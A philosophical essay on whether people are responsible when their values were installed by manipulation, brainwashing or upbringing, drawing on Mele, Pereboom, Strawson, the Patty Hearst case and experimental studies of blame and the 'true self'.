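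Perhaps nobody like Athena could exist. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that a being who came about that way wouldn't have any thoughts, because thoughts need the right kind of causal history. Mele therefore adds what he calls minutelings. Scientists grow a human body that has never been conscious, then give it the complete psychology of an actual person, including copies of that person's memories. The minuteling wakes up, faces a moral decision and lives for at most a minute. Its thoughts have a suitable causal history, so Davidson's objection doesn't apply. But it is debatable whether the minuteling is a new person or the original person in a second place. If it is the original person, it has a past.

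Mele doesn't know whether minutelings are responsible for their decisions, but his condition doesn't depend on the answer. A minuteling has no earlier values to erase, so none of the four parts applies to it. This is why Mele requires only that a person not have a bad history. If responsibility required a good history, nobody could be responsible for the first thing they did, and a single responsible minuteling would refute the theory. Stories like Sally's show that a certain kind of past can take responsibility away, but they don't show that a person needs a past to be responsible. Mele could add that a person must have acted at least once before, but he thinks this would tell us very little more about responsibility.

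Fischer still prefers a positive requirement and defends one in *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021). But Mele's caution seems sensible, though it leads to an uncomfortable comparison. Suppose a minuteling wakes up with Chuck's values and kills someone. Apart from the memories, its mind could be just like Sally's on her bad day, yet Mele's condition would excuse Sally and leave open whether the minuteling is guilty.

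### From brain control to an ordinary life

Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to argue for a much more sweeping conclusion. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and only the cause of his selfishness changes. McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, summarises the original cases, and De Marco and Cyr quote a newer version of the first:

- Case 1: Just before Plum thinks about what to do, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning strongly selfish. They know this will lead him to kill White, which he wouldn't otherwise have done.
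- Case 2: Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, and as a result he kills White.
- Case 3: Plum's family and community trained him to be just as selfish when he was too young to do anything about it.
- Case 4: Plum had a normal upbringing, but he lives in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. In that future he kills White.

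Compatibilists think people can be responsible for what they do even in a deterministic world. Plum meets the conditions they usually set. He has no irresistible urges, he endorses the desire he acts on, he responds to reasons, and he can generally control his behaviour in response to moral reasons. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1 and that no case differs from the next in a way that affects responsibility. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in Case 4 either.

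If Pereboom is right and the world is deterministic, the woman who spent years becoming less selfish deserves no more credit than the one whose brain the elders altered, because neither deserves any. For the same reason, the committed villagers would deserve no more credit than the reward-led villagers. But Pereboom allows that we can enjoy and celebrate a person's good character, and there would still be more to celebrate in the committed village.

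One way to resist is to find a difference between two of the cases. De Marco, in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, distinguishes views that focus on the manipulator from views that focus on how the manipulation bypassed the victim's control over her own mind. According to Pereboom's *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, Fischer thinks that Plum is responsible in Case 2 but not in Case 1, because in Case 1 the mechanism isn't his own. Fischer doesn't think the problem is the presence of a manipulator or determinism. The difference between the cases seems real, because Plum in Case 2 has presumably had years to live with his selfishness and learn how other people react to it, while the button in Case 1 gives him no time to do so.

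Michael McKenna, himself a compatibilist, warns that replies like this may only postpone the problem, since Pereboom can usually change the story until Plum meets whatever condition a critic proposes. Mele's story of Ernie shows how far such changes can go. A goddess, Diana, creates a zygote because she has worked out that it will grow into Ernie, who will perform a certain act thirty years later. Ernie has no mind yet when she does this, so she doesn't bypass his control over it.

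Fischer replies that two ordinary parents might conceive a child in the hope that he would do the same thing thirty years later, and their hopes wouldn't affect his responsibility. Mele answers that Diana, unlike the parents, knows enough to ensure it happens. Her knowledge certainly makes her more responsible for what Ernie does, but it is less clear that it reduces his responsibility, since he would deliberate in the same way whoever had planned his birth.

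In his own reply, McKenna accepts that the cases may not differ in any relevant way, but he reasons from Case 4 back to Case 1. The Plum of Case 4 is a complicated person who can feel remorse or pride and who grew up like anyone else. Someone who hasn't made up her mind about determinism shouldn't assume either that he is responsible or that he isn't. If the cases don't differ in any way that matters, she should be equally undecided about Case 1. McKenna concludes only that Pereboom hasn't shown that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1.

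Pereboom responds that an undecided person should be open to considerations that might clarify things, and that Case 1 is one of them. McKenna concedes that Case 1 counts for something but thinks real-life examples count on the other side. People change suddenly, without choosing to, after a religious conversion or the birth of a child. McKenna also describes a woman whose parent died slowly during the early, brutal days of chemotherapy. She grew up determined not to waste her life, and hardly anyone thinks this makes her less responsible for how she lives it. Mele objects that people in such cases can often accept or reject the change, but McKenna doubts that they always can.

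So the argument can be run in either direction, and it will persuade only people who are surer of their judgment about the button than of their judgment about ordinary life. There is also some reason to doubt that determinism is what excuses Plum. De Marco and Cyr discuss cases in which there is a small chance, right up to the last moment, that the manipulated person will fall unconscious instead of deciding to kill. Nothing determines the decision in these cases, yet the manipulated person still doesn't seem responsible for it.

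### Whose value it is, and who did wrong

Fischer has suggested that stories of manipulation mislead us because we notice that the victim lacks autonomy, or self-government, and wrongly infer that she isn't responsible. Whether a value is a person's own is a separate question, and the answer depends on more than how she acquired it. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, discusses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately addicts herself to heroin to study the experience. Later she decides that the experiment is too dangerous and tries to stop, but she can't. Alice chose to have the craving, but she is no longer autonomous in having it. Weimer concludes that a value remains autonomously a person's own only if she developed it in the right way and keeps some control over it.

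Beth is in nearly the opposite position. She is happy with her devotion to work but had no part in acquiring it. On the account of autonomy that Weimer takes from Mele, a value isn't authentically a person's own if it bypassed her control over her mind and she now can't get rid of it. Both conditions seem to hold for Beth. If she could give up her devotion and decided to keep it, the case for calling it hers would be much stronger.

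Alice's story also shows that someone can be responsible for the effects of a desire that isn't really her own. If she misses a patient's appointment because of the craving, it would be odd for her to give the excuse that the craving isn't really hers, since she knowingly gave it to herself. She is responsible in the way a drunk driver is responsible for an accident he was too drunk to avoid.

Whether the manipulator did wrong is yet another question. Talbert points out that if a stroke had changed Beth in exactly the same way, nobody would have wronged her, though her mind would be no different. The dean's conduct is so offensive because he considered what Beth might say against his plan and decided that it didn't matter enough. The elders treated the second woman in the same way, even though the value they gave her was good. She may well be grateful now, but that isn't much of a defence,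 because they also gave her the values by which she judges what they did.

Even if Sally is to blame for George's death, the psychologists who planned the murder are in no position to blame her. De Marco and Cyr report a version of this idea, in which the victim of manipulation is responsible but the manipulator has no standing to blame her. George's family might be entitled to be angry at Sally, but the same anger would be absurd coming from the psychologists.

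### Kindness that someone else put there

Mele also describes the opposite case, in which the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values and he spends the next day doing charitable things he would never have dreamed of before. Philosophers who think responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons can say that Sally isn't to blame for the murder, because she may have lost that ability when she lost her kindness, but that Chuck deserves praise because he has gained it. De Marco and Cyr note that Dana Nelkin and Ann Whittle accept that Chuck deserves praise. On this view, people can deserve more praise for acting on installed good values than blame for acting on installed bad ones.

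But many people will think that Chuck deserves no credit, just as Sally deserves no blame. Mele treats good and bad values alike in two stories about small children. In the first, Mike, a little rascal, wakes up with the values of Mickey, a very nice boy, and is kind to a playmate. Mele is strongly inclined to say that Mike isn't responsible for this. McKenna objects that any small child's starting values are a matter of luck, so it shouldn't matter how Mike got his. Mele then asks us to imagine that Mickey wakes up with Mike's values and gleefully does something unkind. It would seem unfair to blame Mickey, because he had already begun to learn from the effects of his actions and would almost certainly have behaved well if nobody had interfered. But if Mickey's history affects whether he is responsible, Mike's should too.

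Survey participants may be less even-handed. In *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, Cova predicts that manipulation will lower participants' ratings of responsibility less for good acts than for bad ones.

A better solution is to separate responsibility for an act from responsibility for being the kind of person who does it. McKenna has suggested that victims of a sudden change are as responsible for what they do afterwards as anyone else with the same values, but are responsible for fewer things, because they didn't shape the character they act from. Chuck may earn credit for that day's charitable acts but not for having become charitable, whereas Sally had earned credit for both. Sally may bear some blame for killing George but none for having become a killer, while Chuck is to blame both for his killings and for having become a killer.

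This fits the theory that a right act earns credit when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right. Chuck helps people because they need help, and on this theory it doesn't matter how he came to care. It is harder to accept that Sally is fully to blame for the murder. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* (2020) suggests that a sudden reversal can lessen a person's blame without removing it, and that we should explain away the impression that the person is blameless. That seems right for Sally, who had no chance to learn where her new values would lead before she acted on them. Chuck had no such chance either, so on his first day he should probably get a little less credit than someone who had been kind for years.

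The woman whose brain the elders altered is in the same position as Chuck. When she walks across the village to return a wallet because its owner is worried, she deserves credit for returning it. Her neighbour also deserves credit for having become someone who would return it.

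## How do people judge someone whose values were installed?

Nobody can yet replace a person's values overnight, but in 1976 a San Francisco jury had to judge a woman who seemed to have changed almost as completely as Sally did. Ferzan recounts the case in *Patty Hearst Reconsidered*. Patricia Hearst was a nineteen-year-old heiress when armed members of the Symbionese Liberation Army, a small revolutionary group, took her from her apartment in February 1974 and shut her, blindfolded, in a closet. Ten weeks later, by then calling herself Tania, she helped them rob a bank. A month after that, she fired an automatic rifle at a sports shop to help a member of the group escape from a clerk who had caught him shoplifting. After her arrest in September 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla".

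If Hearst robbed the bank to stay alive, she acted for a reward, in the broad sense that includes escaping a penalty. If she robbed it because she believed in the revolution, she held the value that the robbery seemed to express. But she may have believed in the revolution only because her captors had worn her down with fear and isolation, in which case the value was installed.

Hearst's lawyers' formal defence was duress, which requires a well-grounded fear of imminent death or serious injury and no chance to escape. According to *United States v. Hearst* (1977), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on her appeal, she testified to physical and sexual abuse, long interrogations and threats of death. Two psychiatrists, Louis West and Robert Lifton, testified for her about the effects of her captors' coercion. Their evidence introduced the idea of coercive persuasion, or brainwashing, which fits badly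 with duress because someone who has really been converted will act without being threatened, and duress doesn't require any change of belief.

The prosecutors argued that Hearst had joined willingly. They showed that she had passed up a chance to escape, or at least to give a message to a man whose van the group had stolen, and one of their experts called the robbery "an act of her own free will". The trial judge refused to hear a language expert who would have testified that she hadn't composed the revolutionary messages she recorded. One of the judge's reasons was that it didn't matter who had composed them, only "whether she meant what she said". By that test, a sincere belief would count against her wherever it came from, much as it would on the structural view.

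The jury convicted her, and she received a seven-year sentence. President Jimmy Carter commuted it after she had spent less than two years in custody, and Bill Clinton pardoned her in 2001. We can't tell from the verdict whether the jurors thought nobody had brainwashed her or thought brainwashing was no excuse.

### Whose intent was it?

Two years after the trial, Richard Delgado proposed a new defence in *Ascription of Criminal States of Mind*. He argued that courts could excuse a brainwashed defendant because her captors had implanted the criminal intent, so it wasn't her own. Ferzan describes the reply by another law professor, Joshua Dressler, who thought this would excuse both too many people and too few. If someone indoctrinates a man into caring about the environment and he starts killing polluters, it seems wrong to let him off. And if a belief's origin can excuse a crime, it is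 hard to see why only brainwashing should count, since poverty and childhood abuse also shape what people believe.

Ferzan compares Hearst with Angela DeAngelis, another of the bank robbers. DeAngelis was a head cheerleader from the New Jersey suburbs who got involved in street theatre at college, became more and more political and moved to San Francisco. One possible reason to think her beliefs were more her own than Hearst's is that she had much longer to compare them with everything else she thought. The legal philosopher Michael Moore has similarly suggested that Hearst should have had a defence because she had no fair chance to make the new beliefs part of her character or to reject them.

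A more recent chapter, *Should American Criminal Law Recognize Coercive Indoctrination as a Mitigating Factor?* (2026), argues that indoctrination can reduce an offender's blame for a serious crime but rarely excuses it completely, because the offender usually knew better.

### Bill and Dr. Z

These arguments are about what should excuse someone like Hearst, but experiments can help show what actually leads people to excuse a manipulated person. Sripada (2011), in *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, tested two explanations. Philosophers who think free will is incompatible with determinism say people excuse someone like Professor Plum because he isn't the ultimate source of what he does. Many compatibilists say people excuse him because they assume the manipulation damaged him, perhaps by giving him false information or covering up what he really cares about.

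Sripada gave 240 people a story about Bill, who calmly decides to kill Mrs White, does so and wholeheartedly approves of it afterwards. Dr. Z, an expert in indoctrination, had planned to raise Bill from infancy to want her dead. Half read that Dr. Z carried out the plan. The others read that another family adopted Bill instead and that he came to hate Mrs White by chance. Among those who read that the other family raised Bill, 91% agreed that he killed her of his own free will, compared with 36% of those who read that Dr. Z raised him.

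The participants also rated statements about possible damage, for example that Bill had no opportunity to learn the truth about Mrs White, or that the killing didn't reflect who he was deep down. People who agreed with these statements tended to think Bill was less free. In Sripada's statistical model, these ratings accounted for 82% of the difference that Dr. Z made, and the rest could have been chance.

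Part of that result comes from how the questions were worded, though. Two of the three statements about Bill's deeper self mention Dr. Z by name. One is that Bill killed only because Dr. Z wanted him to, and people who had just read that Dr. Z never raised Bill would naturally disagree. There was also no question about ultimate control, so the two explanations couldn't be compared directly in the model.

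Sripada's second study is more persuasive. Another 120 people read that Dr. Z had raised Bill, but also that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66% said he killed her of his own free will. Dr. Z had just as much control over Bill's upbringing as before, so the answers probably changed because people no longer imagined that Bill was ignorant. Average agreement with the statements about bad information fell from 63% to 30%. But 66% is well short of 91%, so some people may excuse Bill simply because somebody else made him what he is.

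### What the manipulator does and wants

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments to find out which part of manipulation matters most. In one story, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee below. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he jumps up, knocks the table over and kills a man, just as the tourist planned. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee. The coffee splashes the businessman, who would rather kill someone than get scalded, and he kills the man in the same way.

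The first experiment, with 480 people, confirmed that people hold someone less responsible for an act when he was manipulated into it. The other six varied one factor at a time, such as whether the manipulator foresaw the victim's act or intended the death. People judged the victim least responsible when the manipulation bypassed his own thinking, as the drug does, instead of influencing him through his surroundings.

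It isn't clear whether anyone bypassed Hearst's thinking. The writer Jeffrey Toobin, whose history of the case Ferzan draws on, believes that her captors mostly talked to her and that some of what they said began to make sense to her. That sounds like ordinary persuasion, except that she couldn't leave.

Murray and Lombrozo also report Adam Feltz's finding that participants excused a person less when a brain tumour had caused that person's desires than when someone else had. If that is generally true, people would probably blame Natalie, whose values changed in an electromagnetic storm, more than they blame Sally. Since the two women's minds are alike, people must be responding partly to something outside their minds.

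Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, found more direct evidence of this. In their first study, 78 participants read about a food shortage that led a group of workers to raid a village, steal food and kill innocent people. Depending on the version, the government had destroyed food supplies either on purpose, to provoke the raid, or by accident. The workers faced the same shortage in both versions, and nothing suggested that they knew of any plan. But participants blamed them less when the government had planned the raid, giving an average rating of 4.35 rather than 5.32.

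Phillips and Shaw found that how far people thought the manipulator had *made* the others act helped to explain the results. They also tested whether people have only so much blame to give and had given most of it to the scheming government, but this didn't explain the results when they used more participants and three more stories.

In another study, 334 people read that the government wanted the workers to attack a particular village. Participants blamed the workers slightly more for attacking a different village (4.27) than for attacking the intended one (3.89). Phillips and Shaw conclude that blame depends on how closely the act matches the manipulator's intention. But the workers had heard only that the first village had spare food, so those who attacked the other one also had a worse excuse.

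Sripada's explanation therefore seems incomplete, because a secret plan doesn't change the workers' information or their deeper selves. People may be mistaken about the workers, since a hungry man deciding whether to kill a farmer for his grain faces the same choice whatever the government intended.

All of these experiments are about people who do something terrible, so they don't show what participants would have thought if Dr. Z had raised Bill to rescue Mrs White.

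### The true self

Other research suggests that they would have judged him differently. In *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) asked 54 students about Jim, whose feelings conflict with his beliefs. Half read that Jim believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. The other half read that he believes in discrimination but sometimes feels a pull towards equality, rather like Huckleberry Finn. In both stories, he wishes the feeling would go away.

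If valuing something requires believing it to be good, Jim doesn't value what he is drawn to in either story. But on a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), the students agreed more that he actually values equality (4.41) than that he actually values discrimination (6.63). They also thought equality was closer to his "true self", the person he really is deep down, and this statistically accounted for much of the difference. They rated his beliefs and feelings similarly in both stories, so they hadn't misunderstood them.

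Judgments about a person's true self also depend on who is judging. Newman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment about a man whose beliefs about homosexuality conflict with his feelings. Some participants read that he feels disgust at gay people but believes, on reflection, that homosexuality is fine. Others read that he wants to sleep with men but believes, on reflection, that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals tended to say that the belief was part of his true self only when it was favourable to gay people, while conservatives tended to say so only when it was unfavourable.

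Newman and colleagues think that this habit affects praise and blame too. Earlier research had found that people get less blame for a bad act if overwhelming emotion drove them to it, but no less praise for a good one. Perhaps only the bad impulse seems foreign to the person. But when Newman and colleagues repeated the experiment, acting on impulse lowered blame by about 0.7 points and praise by about 0.3, and the difference could have been due to chance.

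David Faraci and David Shoemaker have found a similar imbalance in how people judge someone whose deprived childhood left them ignorant of right and wrong. The ignorance reduces blame for bad acts more than it reduces praise for good ones. Faraci and Shoemaker doubt that this is simply because people presume that everyone is good underneath. Another possible explanation is that doing right is harder for someone who learned the wrong lessons as a child. That would make a good act more impressive and a bad act easier to forgive, whatever the person is like deep down.

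### The same changes, judged by liberals and conservatives

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the original true-self experiments with 803 Americans, using methods they had committed to in advance. In the first, each participant read about four people who had changed for the better, four who had changed for the worse and four whose change was morally neutral. Participants could attribute each change to the person's true self or to a "surface self", meaning things the person had learned from society or other people. On average, they attributed 2.7 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.1 of the bad ones and 1.5 of the neutral ones.

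The difference varied widely from story to story. When a police officer changed for the better, 79% of participants attributed the change to the true self, compared with 50% when the officer changed for the worse. For a romantic partner there was no clear difference. For a boss the result was reversed: 44% attributed a change for the better to the true self, compared with 59% for a change for the worse. Perhaps people suspect that a boss who becomes nicer has something to gain.

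In the second experiment, everyone judged the same eight changes. Four were in a conservative direction, such as an atheist becoming religious, and four were in a liberal direction, such as someone who had denied global warming coming to support the environment. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each change was the person's true self emerging:

| | Conservative changes | Liberal changes |
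|---|---|---|
| 218 conservatives | 6.63 | 5.57 |
| 414 liberals | 4.89 | 6.11 |

The same pattern appeared in the original experiment, but it explained only about 4% of the relevant variation in the ratings, compared with about 35% in the replication.

### Approving of a value and knowing where it came from

These results are especially relevant to installed values because participants who chose the surface self were saying that a change came from other people. Participants had little to go on except descriptions of what the person had been like before and after the change, and they were more likely to see outside influence when they disapproved of the result.

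An observer who thinks this way might call a cruel value foreign and a kind one authentic even if the same brainwasher had installed both. So when people say that the woman who killed George "wasn't really Sally", they may partly be expressing disapproval of murder. Such judgements are still some evidence, because people also respond to how a person got their values. Bill committed the same murder in every version of Sripada's story, yet people judged him very differently when Dr. Z had raised him. But these judgements are weak evidence for comparing Sally with Chuck on the day he wakes up kind, because approval alone could make his new values look more authentic than hers.

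People with first-hand knowledge of Hearst's case disagreed in the same way. After Hearst took the name Tania, her mother said she thought the group had killed Patty. Hearst, while on the run, called the change political development and the idea of brainwashing "bullshit". Someone who shared the group's politics but still thought its members had forced them on her would have been a more informative witness. Similarly, if believers and atheists agree that a new convert was pressured into her faith, their feelings about the faith can't explain their agreement.

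A defender of ordinary judgement can reply that it may matter whether a value is good. Some philosophers think that responsibility depends on moral competence, the ability to recognise good reasons and act on them. A man who gives up discriminating may have noticed that other people matter as much as he does, and he has to notice this for himself even if a friend points it out. If he instead comes to despise his neighbours, he has more likely stopped recognising a good reason. On this view, people who praise Chuck for his installed kindness and excuse Sally for the murder needn't be biased, since he has gained moral competence and she may have lost it.

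This is a good reply about responsibility, but it doesn't settle whose value it is. The villager whose brain the elders altered may now be as morally competent as anyone, but the elders gave her the concern that makes her so. Lee and Feldman's results also show liberals and conservatives ranking the same changes in opposite orders, so moral competence can't explain both rankings. At least one group was judging by something else, and presumably both felt that they could see who the person really was.

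## Can anyone choose the values and beliefs they grew up with?

Nearly everyone's upbringing raises the same problem as brainwashing. A villager whose mother taught her at four to think about whoever lost the wallet couldn't assess the lesson or consent to it, so her concern was, strictly speaking, installed at first, just like the one the elders put in her neighbour's brain. If everyone's values start that way, it is hard to see how anyone could have chosen theirs.

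In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) argues that nobody can choose their values and beliefs in a way that would make them ultimately responsible for what they do. His "Basic Argument" starts from the claim that when a person acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally. To be truly responsible for the act, she must therefore be truly responsible for being like that, which means she must have chosen it. But she can't make a reasoned choice about what to be like unless she already has some preferences or ideals to choose by. She must be responsible for those as well, so she must have chosen them using still earlier principles, and so on. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so Strawson concludes that nobody is truly responsible for anything.

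The committed villager worked for years to become less selfish, perhaps because she was lonely. Someone who didn't mind being lonely wouldn't have started, and someone with less patience would have given up. Strawson accepts that she changed herself, but argues that her wish to change and her success both depended on what she was already like, which she owed to her genes and early experience. If a random event in her brain also played a part, she wouldn't be responsible for that either. So unlike Pereboom's argument about Professor Plum, Strawson's works whether or not the world is deterministic.

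The responsibility that Strawson rules out is the kind people would need for it to make sense that justice could send some of them to hell forever and others to heaven. He thinks most people believe they have it. Suppose you are on your way to buy a cake with your last ten pounds, and someone outside the shop is collecting for Oxfam. What you do next seems entirely up to you, and it will still seem so even if you accept Strawson's argument. In an interview, *The Buck Stops -- Where?*, Strawson says that philosophers can prove his conclusion with complete certainty but that he can't really accept it himself.

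Hartman replies in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense is divided about whether responsibility requires self-creation. People often say that a cruel man had a terrible childhood, as if that excused him, and then blame him for his cruelty anyway. If ordinary judgements conflict, Strawson can't rely only on the ones that support his argument.

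### Growing up by degrees

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg discussed a similar puzzle in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980). Parents should let a child help decide who she becomes, but the adult whose wishes they want to respect doesn't exist yet, and her wishes will depend partly on how they raise her. Feinberg answered that nobody makes herself from nothing. A baby has a temperament and some rough inclinations. Other people do most of the shaping at first, but the child contributes a little, and the slightly more developed child who results contributes a little more, until she is grown up and largely in charge.

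Strawson could agree with all of this, because he and Feinberg are measuring different things. Let *u* be the share of a person's character that traces back in the end to things she didn't choose. At birth, *u* = 1. Suppose that at the next stage a share *a* of what shapes her comes from the person she already is, and the rest comes from outside. Then the new value of *u* is

(1 − *a*) × 1 + *a* × *u* = (1 − *a*) + *a* = 1.

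The same is true at every later stage, however large *a* becomes. So Strawson is right that the gradual process of growing up never reduces *u*. But Feinberg is interested in *a*, which might be 0.1 for a five-year-old child and 0.8 for a thirty-year-old woman.

*u* may be what counts in deciding who deserves hell. But it is 1 for everybody, so it can't distinguish the woman who worked on her selfishness from the one whose brain the elders altered. The first woman contributed a great deal to her change and the second contributed nothing, which is presumably what people mean when they say that only one of them chose her values.

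Mele is more interested in when a child first becomes responsible for something. His example is Mickey, the nice little boy from the stories about swapped values, except that this time nobody has interfered with him. Mickey has only just met Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for responsibility, because he has begun to see that people can fairly be pleased or cross with him about what he does. If he then does something kind for a playmate, he plausibly deserves a little credit, even though he wasn't responsible for anything before.

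A child's first responsible act is likely to be small, such as helping another child find his shoes. Mele suggests that someone with no responsibility at all for the state of mind behind an act may lack "full-blown" responsibility for the act, which leaves room for a lesser kind. That seems right for helping with the shoes. It also helps explain why stories about adults who spring into existence and commit murder are so confusing, since these adults are as new to responsible action as the child but commit a very serious crime.

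Mele doesn't offer a full theory of how children become responsible. Michael McKenna has suggested that some values are objectionable enough to damage a small child's ability to act morally at all. A boy who had learned to see other children's pain as a joke might not be able to see it as a reason to stop hurting them.

Strawson would say that Mickey isn't truly responsible even for finding the shoes. But we can thank him for it without thinking he deserves eternal bliss. Once he deserves a little credit for what he does, he can begin to deserve some for what he becomes, because children learn to like helping people partly by doing it.

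### Paying someone to believe

Holding a value also requires believing that it is good, so choosing a value would mean choosing a belief. Suppose one of the reward-led villagers thinks that careless people deserve to lose their money. The council offers a thousand coins to anyone who sincerely believes otherwise by Friday. He would love the coins, but it isn't clear that he can do anything to earn them.

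Doxastic voluntarism is the claim that people can form beliefs directly for reasons unrelated to whether the beliefs are true (Levy and Mandelbaum 2014, *The Powers that Bind*). Hardly anyone thinks that people can do this with any belief whatsoever. If someone offered you a thousand coins, you could raise your arm, but you couldn't decide to believe that today is Wednesday when you know it is Monday.

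The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that people can't believe at will because of what belief is: it aims at truth. People can't blush at will either, but we can easily imagine someone who could. *Controlling Attitudes* (Hieronymi, 2004) quotes his argument, which goes roughly as follows. If the villager could acquire a belief at will, he could acquire it whether or not it was true. But if he knew he had acquired it that way, he couldn't still regard it as a belief, since he would know that he hadn't been trying to get at the truth. So whenever he had used this power, he would have to think that he hadn't. Yet someone who could believe at will would surely know that he could, and it is hard to see how he could know this if he had to think he had never done it.

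Jonathan Bennett countered Williams's argument with the Credamites, imaginary people who occasionally will themselves to believe something and then forget that they did so. Each Credamite knows that he sometimes does this, but never knows that he acquired a belief he still holds in this way. Hieronymi accepts that the example defeats the argument as it stands but thinks Williams's conclusion is right.

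Her own explanation begins with two kinds of reason. Suppose your life depends on convincing a court that the butler is innocent, but you think he is guilty and you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence, but finding that reason convincing only convinces you that the belief would be useful. If you learned instead that he was in another city that night, and found this convincing, you would already believe he was innocent without having to do anything further.

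The thousand coins are a reason of the first kind. They make it profitable to believe that careless people don't deserve their losses, but they aren't evidence that the belief is true. The offer might be weak evidence if the council were known for its wisdom and paid only for true beliefs. But then the villager would be relying on the council's judgement, and an offer of one coin would be equally good evidence.

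Some philosophers think that people have a more limited power to believe at will. Keith Frankish argues that when the evidence already slightly favours a claim, an undecided person can come to believe it by adopting a policy of relying on it when she reasons about what is true. Levy and Mandelbaum reply that adopting the policy doesn't by itself make her more confident, because she would be no more surprised than before to find out that the claim was false.

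So the villager has only roundabout ways to get the coins. He can pretend, like the greengrocer with the regime's slogans in his window, and his conduct may be the same as a believer's. He could also make some beliefs true by changing the facts. Hieronymi points out that if you have a reason to believe the lights are on in your office, you can go and switch them on. But he can't make it true by Friday that careless people don't deserve their losses. He can, though, try to change how the question looks to him.

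### Pascal's advice

In the *Pensées* (1670), Blaise Pascal argues that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If there is any chance above zero that God exists and rewards believers, the expected reward is also infinite, which is larger than anything a person could gain by not believing. Pascal then imagines an unbeliever who accepts this argument and still can't believe. He advises the man to do what others like him did before they came to believe, such as taking holy water and having masses said.

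Levy and Mandelbaum describe a way to acquire a religious belief by choice. You spend time with believers, read religious books, and try to think and act as a believer would. This works only some of the time, perhaps because people tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they do. When it works, you still remember how you got the belief, but the evidence now looks different to you. It seems to you that you manipulated yourself into believing something that happens to be well supported.

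A convert should be uneasy that the holy water and the company would presumably have worked just as well if God didn't exist, and that a similar programme might have given him a different religion. But if he read arguments he had never taken seriously before, he may have learned something, even though he read them only in the hope of heaven. To find out, he would have to judge whether the arguments are good, setting aside how he came to read them and how much he would like them to be sound.

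Sincere belief alone also wouldn't take him out of the reward-led group. He might be certain that God exists and still go to church only to be saved. To hold the value, he would have to care about God, or about what God asks of him, for its own sake. Nobody can start doing that on demand either. Kawall, in *Autonomy, Agency, and the Value of Enduring Beliefs*, compares beliefs with desires because people influence both mainly by choosing what to read, what to look into and whom to listen to. A reward-led villager who moved to the committed village tomorrow therefore couldn't immediately come to share its values.

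Rewards change people's beliefs more easily when they aren't trying to change them. Levy and Mandelbaum describe a 1954 study in which students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched the same film of a rough football game between their teams. On average, the Princeton students saw twice as many infractions by Dartmouth players as the Dartmouth students saw. Similarly, a man who would like to keep a wallet he has found may notice that it is made of expensive leather and conclude that the owner won't miss the money. He hasn't decided to believe this, and would deny that the money influenced him. Levy and Mandelbaum think that people who know about these tendencies have a duty to avoid triggering them. Looking for the owner's address before counting the cash would help him do this.

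### An accident of education

Parents and teachers also influence what people believe. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. There he came to accept the distinction between analytic statements, which are true because of what their words mean, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and synthetic statements, whose truth also depends on what the world is like. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept this distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, though both groups knew the same arguments. He concluded that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard, and this disturbed him.

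One reply is that it shouldn't bother him, because where he studied doesn't change whether he has good reasons for accepting the distinction. Ronald Dworkin thought that a person in this position could count himself lucky that his upbringing led him to the truth. But Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, shows that the same reasoning would protect beliefs we ought to doubt. If you learned that someone had hypnotised you into believing that Portland is the capital of Maine, you ought to doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

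Some causes of a belief are also good grounds for it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because of something one remembers. Cohen's problem is that choosing Oxford gave him no such grounds.

According to Vavova, White thinks that Cohen should worry only because intelligent people who know the same arguments disagree with him. On White's view, the story about Oxford explains the disagreement but gives Cohen no further reason to worry. Suppose Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen had good reason to think that any it admitted would reject the distinction. White agrees that Cohen should still worry, but thinks this is because those students would disagree with him while being as clever and well informed as he is.

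Vavova thinks that disagreement is just one kind of evidence that a person has made a mistake. If you discovered that a dictator had brainwashed everybody in your country, you would have reason to doubt your beliefs about him, and it wouldn't be reassuring that nobody disagreed with you. That seems right, and it matters for values because children often grow up among people who all agree.

Vavova's main example is an experiment in which you read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients, and the data convince you that they do. The experimenters then tell you that they gave half the participants subliminal cues to read the data a certain way, and that everyone who got the cues believed what they suggested. They won't say which group you were in. It would be silly to reply, "Well, pets do help, so I must have been in the group without cues." Vavova says you now have about a 50%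 chance of having misread the data. The chance may be higher. If the cues favoured pets and the data convinced only half of the people who saw no cues, then out of every 100 participants, 50 would believe that pets help because of the cues and 25 would believe it without them, so two thirds of the believers would have had the cues.

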